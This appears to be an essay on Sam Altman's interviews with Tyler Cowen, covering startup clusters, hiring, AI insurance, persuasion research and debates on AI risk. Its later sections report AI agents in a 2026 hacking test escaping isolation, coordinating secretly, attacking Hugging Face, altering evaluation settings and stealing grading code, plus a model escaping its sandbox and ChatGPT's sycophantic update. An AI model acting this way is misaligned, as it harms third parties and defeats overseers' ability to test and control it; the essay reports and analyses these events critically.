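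The premise goes back to Graham, who argued in *Black Swan Farming* that if a good idea were obviously good, someone else would already have done it. Altman also complained that people in coworking spaces aren't very ambitious, and that their lack of ambition spreads to others there.

The argument is plausible, but Altman gave no evidence that Y Combinator's rivals failed because of their offices. They also lacked its founders, reputation and alumni. Altman gave a different explanation for Y Combinator's early success in *PG and Jessica* (2020), where he said the "entire secret" was Graham and his co-founder Jessica Livingston. Office neighbours can also be useful, especially if they spot a real flaw in an idea before a founder has spent two years on it.

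Altman wanted founders to know one another. He thought Y Combinator's main advantage was a network effect, in which each new company makes membership more valuable to the others. He said most venture firms promote network effects to their startups but stay small themselves, whereas Y Combinator hoped to grow tenfold and then tenfold again. Altman (2017) had appealed to Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value is proportional to the square of its membership, so ten times as many companies would make it 100 times as valuable. The law must overstate the gain at some point, because a founder can't get to know ten times as many people in a network of 20,000 as in one of 2,000.

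### St. Louis and San Francisco

Cowen asked what Altman would do for St. Louis with $200 million. Altman said he would start a venture fund, hire very good investors to run it, and back promising startups that agreed to move there. He might offer them a higher valuation as an incentive. He would move enough of them into one part of the city at once to start a network effect.

The best startups have the least reason to move, so a fund that pays founders to relocate may attract those with the fewest other offers. Altman learned from Loopt, his first startup, that you can't create a market where there is no demand, and the same may be true of startup clusters. In *PG and Jessica* he wrote that almost no attempts to copy Y Combinator elsewhere work.

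Cowen asked the question again in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), raising the budget to $1 billion. Altman said he would start something like Y Combinator in St. Louis and persuade AI founders to move there. He had forgotten his first answer and took it as a good sign that the two were similar. When Cowen objected that AI was clustered in the Bay Area, Altman said the plan might work only because he would be running it, and that even this might be "hopelessly naive".

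His feelings about San Francisco changed more. In 2019 he called it an awful city for a sense of community. He said nobody in St. Louis would have walked past a person who had collapsed in the street, while people in San Francisco did so on their way to work. He blamed the city government for the housing and drug crises, and said that cold evenings also hurt the sense of community by keeping people from sitting outside. But he also blamed the technology industry, because a city dominated by one industry that rewards wealth above all struggles to hold a community together. If his plan for St. Louis worked, it could create the same problem there. By 2025 he said that he loved San Francisco and hoped it was making a comeback, but that he was too biased to judge.

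### What carried over to OpenAI

At the event, a physics student from Berkeley asked what physicists should work on. Altman said too many of them were chasing the same grand theory, and suggested that some work on nuclear fusion or come to OpenAI, "because physicists are usually the smartest people". He had told Cowen earlier that raw intelligence was not what set founders apart, so he evidently looked for something different in researchers.

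The following year, Altman wrote in *Researchers and Founders* that researchers and founders differed more than he had expected. For example, he had assumed that great people everywhere had very high self-belief, but found that not all of them did. He also found that both groups were persistent, full of ideas, quick to try things and impatient with rules that made no sense to them. In 2025 he told Cowen that he very rarely got to assign anyone their work, because researchers will work on what they choose.

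Hiring for chips and devices made Altman more cautious. Hardware takes longer and costs more to develop, and mistakes are more expensive, so he spent more time getting to know people before trusting them with a job. The ten-minute interview makes more sense for a venture investor, who can write off a bad choice, than for an employer, who has to work with the person. He otherwise kept the same approach of finding effective, fast-moving people, agreeing on the goal and letting them get on with it. He said OpenAI's chip team resembled its research team more than a chip company, and that he didn't yet know whether that was a good sign.

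He also asked candidates how they used AI. He saw it as a "yellow flag" if they treated it only as a better search engine, and a green one if they had thought seriously about what their working day would look like in three years. Cowen pointed out that people will lie to OpenAI about this. Asking for specific examples would help, but a good answer, like a fast email reply, is easy to prepare.

Altman told Cowen in 2019 that he was a good leader and a weaker manager. In a conversation with Reid Hoffman that Y Combinator (2018) published, he said he should have learned sooner that most employees don't want to work 100 hours a week. He also said in Y Combinator's *Interview with Sam Altman from The High Growth Handbook* that a good chief executive has to let some things fall apart.

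Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in mid-2025, described the company in a mostly admiring essay, *Reflections on OpenAI*. During French-Owen's year there, the staff grew from just over 1,000 to more than 3,000. People acted on good ideas without asking permission, and his small team launched Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks. But three or four groups had built rival prototypes of it first, and the rapid growth strained everything from reporting lines to hiring. Cowen was probably referring to this essay when he asked Altman why OpenAI hardly used email. Altman complained that Slack, the messaging service OpenAI used instead, created "a lot of fake work".

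Speed has other drawbacks. In Stanford eCorner's *Speed Versus Long-Term Success* (2024), the Stanford professors Bob Sutton and Huggy Rao warned AI companies against hiring as fast as they can, and Rao described research linking an emphasis on speed to errors and lies. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer response, he and Greg Brockman defended OpenAI's safety record and promised rigorous testing.

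The same week, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that employees who left OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. OpenAI then released most former staff from the promise. Piper later reported that Altman had signed company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. He may not have read every clause before signing, but as a manager he was responsible for checking them.

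Altman (2026) accepted some of the criticism. In a post that April he wrote that his aversion to conflict had caused great pain for him and OpenAI, and that he had handled himself badly in the 2023 dispute with the board. He added that OpenAI was no longer a "scrappy startup" and needed to operate more predictably.

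## Where Altman, Cowen and Mowshowitz disagree

Few people seem to have published reactions to Altman's comments on AI in the 2019 interview. When Cowen announced the 2025 interview in *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*, he excerpted only exchanges about GPT-6 and the prospect of an AI chief executive. He gave no opinion there on whether AI is dangerous.

Altman and Cowen agreed on much in their 2025 interview. Their clearest dispute about risk, near the end, was over whether AI could change what people believe without anyone intending it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a long commentary on the interview, thought both men had avoided the most important subject.

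### What Altman expected in October 2025

Altman told Cowen that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had given the first glimmer of AI doing new science, and that GPT-6 might really be able to do it. When Cowen asked what a laboratory should do on its first morning with GPT-6, Altman suggested typing in the questions its researchers were stuck on. He was right about the direction. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis by the end of November 2026, which threw the mathematical world into disarray. Mathematics may be the easy case, though, since most sciences also need experiments, which take time however good the idea is.

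Altman was bolder about companies, saying it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. Cowen suggested starting with the finance department, but Altman meant the whole company. He expected AI to do most of the work of running a substantial division within a few years, and offered to stay on himself for the public appearances. Cowen forecast that two or three people with AIs would run a billion-dollar company in about two and a half years. He had once thought it would take one year, but had since become more pessimistic about the humans. Altman agreed that people's distrust would probably delay all this for longer than any weakness in the AI.

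Neither man asked what it would mean for an AI to run the company that trains and tests the next AI. An AI chief executive at a hotel chain could do a lot of damage, but one at OpenAI could also influence its successors' goals and how carefully anyone checks them. Human directors could still dismiss it in principle, but that can be hard even with a human chief executive, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

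Altman and Cowen disagreed more openly about poetry. Cowen thought AI would soon write a poem worth 8.8 out of 10 but might never reach 10, because developers train models against scoring guides, and a great poem may have qualities that no guide covers. Altman replied that AI would reach 10 and Cowen wouldn't care, since readers want to know that a person wrote the poem. He also thought that people who can recognise a great poem might be enough to train a model, even if none of them can write one.

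### Who pays when AI goes wrong

Cowen said the federal government insures nuclear power and asked whether it would end up insuring AI companies too. Altman replied that the government is in effect the insurer of last resort for anything big enough, as past financial crises had shown. Neither he nor Cowen wanted the government to write OpenAI's insurance policies.

Nuclear insurance is a better model than Cowen suggested. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds it, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Congress has to decide what to do only above that limit. A similar scheme for AI would make developers pay for one another's accidents, giving each a reason to watch the others.

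The remark instead caused trouble because the interview came out on 5 November 2025, the same day that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference she expected a federal "backstop" for the financing of its data centres. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* put the two statements together, although Altman had made his almost three weeks earlier, in answer to a question about insurance. Readers had some reason to be suspicious, since Dataconomy put OpenAI's planned data centre projects at $1.4 trillion, 70 times its annual revenue of $20 billion.

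Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, as Bloomberg Government reported. He said it had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. According to CIOL's *Let the Market Decide*, Altman accepted the state as an insurer of last resort but not as a financier of private construction. That distinction is reasonable, but a government acting as an insurer would normally be allowed to inspect what it insures.

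Altman wanted a threshold for inspecting AI systems. He told Cowen that most need no special oversight, but that an agent (an AI that takes actions by itself) might need some if it had a serious chance of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts. Cowen asked what anyone could do if such an agent rented its computers from a semi-rogue state. Altman didn't know, but his "naive take" was that governments should urgently solve the same problem for human criminals, since AI would pose a worse version of it. Cowen pointed out that AI would improve defences too.

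A threshold spares small developers a lot of needless paperwork. It also requires someone to measure what a system can do before the system does it, and Altman did not say who that would be.

### Accidental takeover

Altman divided most thinking about AI safety into two camps, one worried that bad people will use AI to do harm and the other that a misaligned AI will deliberately take over the world. He found a neglected third possibility, an accidental takeover, "much scarier and more interesting". In the Conversations with Tyler transcript, he described the whole world talking to one model, with the two continually learning from each other. Somewhere in that loop, the model picks up an idea and subtly convinces everyone of it, without any person or the model having planned to.

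OpenAI had already had a small accident of this kind. In April 2025 it updated the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using, and found within days that the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. It withdrew the update and later explained that, among other changes, it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. People like to be told they are right, and training on their approval taught the model to do that, though no one at OpenAI had intended it.

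ChatGPT's scale makes Altman's worry plausible. He told Cowen that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week, that the figure might be 30% a year later, and that users had consistently rated it their most trusted product from a big technology company. Newspaper readers all see the same page and can argue about it, but each ChatGPT user has a private conversation, so a slight slant across all those conversations would be hard for anyone to see.

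OpenAI's own plans would make the problem worse. Altman hoped to give everybody a superintelligence that connects to all their services and gets to know them over their whole lives, which is when one model could influence people most. He offered no remedy. Competition between several models might help, but less if they are all trained on the same internet and on one another's output.

Altman was less worried about chatbots that feed a user's delusions, which he called a very tiny problem but "not a zero thing". He spoke of a few basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of users. With about 800 million weekly users, each basis point is 80,000 people. Ten days after the recording, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people. That is a large number for a problem he called very tiny, though many of them would have been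 ill anyway.

Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and that he worries about this less than many of his friends in AI do. "I hope you're right," Altman said.

### How far AI can shift beliefs

Cowen has decades of experience, but a professor can't spend ten minutes alone with every student on every subject. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested AI in one-on-one conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 models about political issues and measured their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale. The average conversation moved people by about 9 points. A model tuned to be as persuasive as possible moved them by about 16, and by 26 if they had initially disagreed.

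When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, roughly 40% of the shift remained. If people had one such conversation a month, and each worked as well as the first, the shift would level off at about 1.7 times its original size, or 16 points for the average model. Later conversations would probably have less effect, because the first one uses up the best arguments.

Voters are harder to persuade about candidates. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked more than 2,300 Americans to talk with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect researchers had measured for campaign advertisements in the two previous elections. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland,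 the shift was about 10 points.

These results count against Cowen's claim that people are hard to persuade, at least when they are paid to listen. They don't directly test Altman's claim, because the researchers told the models to persuade, while Altman was talking about influence that nobody intends. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models persuaded mainly by packing in factual claims, and that the more persuasive versions were less accurate. A model that merely has a slant wouldn't pack in claims to the same degree.

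Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues came closer to Altman's scenario in *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. Those people wrote more in favour of that side and leaned towards it in a survey afterwards, even though the assistant never argued with them. Several of the same researchers later repeated the result with over 2,500 people and found that warning them about the bias did not protect them.

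A slanted model can shift opinions without arguing, though the researchers added the slant deliberately. Nobody has shown the full loop, in which a model acquires a belief by accident, spreads it through a population and then learns it back from those people. Altman's worry deserves more attention than Cowen gave it. But most of the evidence is about shifts of a few points, which could decide a close election but are far from taking over the world.

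### Cowen and Scott Alexander

Cowen's calm about persuasion fits his general view of AI risk. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a fundamental technology. Nobody who saw the first printing presses could have predicted what they would do to religion, war and science. He considered human extinction one distant possibility among many, and thought that careful reasoning towards it mostly shows how easy it is to imagine things going wrong. He supported work on AI safety, but thought that America should go ahead with AI because rivals such as China would build it anyway.

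The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. Alexander accused Cowen of arguing that since we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He wrote that if astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching Earth, the situation would be about as uncertain as possible, and nobody would find that reassuring.

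Alexander is right that ignorance alone can't make a risk small. His version of Cowen's argument is a little unfair, though, because Cowen was also relying on a track record. People have feared many new technologies, and most of them left the world richer. Alexander and Cowen really disagree about whether AI belongs on that list. A printing press never did anything its owner hadn't set it up to do, and the track record is only useful if AI is similar in this respect, which was harder to believe by the summer of 2026.

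### What Mowshowitz thought was missing

Mowshowitz wrote that Altman and Cowen's whole 2025 conversation rested on an unstated understanding that nobody would mention existential risk or the likelihood that AI will transform the world. He thought both men were happy with this. He was willing to discuss the rest on those terms, but pointed out where he found them absurd.

Taken literally, this isn't quite true. Altman brought up AI takeover himself, and said there was a significant chance that the social contract would have to change. But he spent only one sentence on deliberate takeover, describing it as something other people worry about, and Cowen didn't follow up.

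The omission matters because Altman used to be much blunter, and a listener who knew only the 2025 interview would not guess that. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Mowshowitz had made the same complaint before. In *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von*, he described how Von, a comedian, asked Altman what he feared about AI. Altman talked about a problem that GPT-5 had solved and he hadn't, then about the mental health of heavy users. Mowshowitz called the second a real concern, but asked why Altman didn't mention losing control of AI. Altman had been more direct with Lex Fridman in March 2024, when he said loss of control was not his top worry at that moment, though it had been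 at times and might be again. Mowshowitz's notes, *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman*, also record Altman saying that he was a trusting person who didn't worry about edge cases until the board fired him. Altman was talking about people, but the habit is still uncomfortable in someone whose products have hundreds of millions of users, because at that scale edge cases happen every day.

The last exchange of the 2025 interview shows what Mowshowitz meant. Cowen asked what question Altman would most like an expert to answer. Altman had one ready because an acquaintance had offered to put a question about AI to the Dalai Lama. Altman wanted to know what you should type into a superintelligence before you let it improve itself and send probes to the stars, assuming it is finished and safety-tested and people can still supervise it, but he had no tentative answer.

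Altman's question is a good one about what people want, and he asked Cowen to take it "spiritually, not literally". But it assumes that the tests worked and that supervision will last, and Mowshowitz worries about both. It also has one person at the keyboard make the choice, whereas in 2019 Altman said that humanity as a whole should make such choices.

### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when some of them broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI also disclosed that five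 agents had got into its own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. It called the break-in a "warning shot".

In the incident, the agents pursued a narrow goal, a better understanding of their test, by means that OpenAI had not allowed. This fits neither of the camps that Altman described to Cowen, because no bad person directed the agents and they were not trying to take over the world. It is misalignment without an AI that "wakes up", and it is roughly what many safety researchers had warned about for years. The incident also shows a weakness in Altman's threshold, because the agents had attacked another company before anyone had decided that they needed that much oversight.

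Altman could still defend his ranking by arguing that people notice a break-in and can fix the cause, while a slow change in what everyone believes might never be noticed. But this break-in was visible partly because the agents were not very good at hiding it, or had no reason to. More capable agents might leave less evidence. It seems reasonable to work more urgently on a danger that has happened once on a small scale than on one that nobody has yet observed in full, and OpenAI's actions that autumn suggest that Altman came to agree.

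### Pacing

Altman came to support slower development in stages. After employees of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in July 2026, he said he supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. Landymore reported that OpenAI paused training in September after a model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the internet. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, said Altman had told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories.

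Altman made a longer public statement on Sunday 13 September, soon after Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had called for a slower pace. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted pacing would have a downside and thought it worthwhile anyway. His own words were more careful than the headlines, which said that he wanted to slow AI down. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote, adding that rapid progress would continue, as quoted by Kumar in *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'*.

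The one specific change in the statement was that OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe enough, before any large round of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) that might make a model much more capable. Earlier safety frameworks had focused on finished models just before release. The change is an improvement because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Altman also backed independent audits and federal rules, and said that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before they start. He wanted Washington's help with international coordination, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

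None of this was a complete reversal, since OpenAI had already said in its April 2026 principles that it expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further. Mowshowitz also favours pacing, but doubts that moderate caution will be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he discussed OpenAI's failures in the cyber tests and weighed the danger of one dominant AI project against that of many competing ones.

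On 30 November Altman went further, arguing with Greg Brockman in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they wanted every leading laboratory to make the same commitment. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable.

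This is a big change from 13 months earlier, when he ranked deliberate takeover below a subtler worry. But there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter than people an AI is, especially one that can prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at tasks an office worker finds easy. On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Outsiders could check those promises with a calendar, if the dates they were given were honest.
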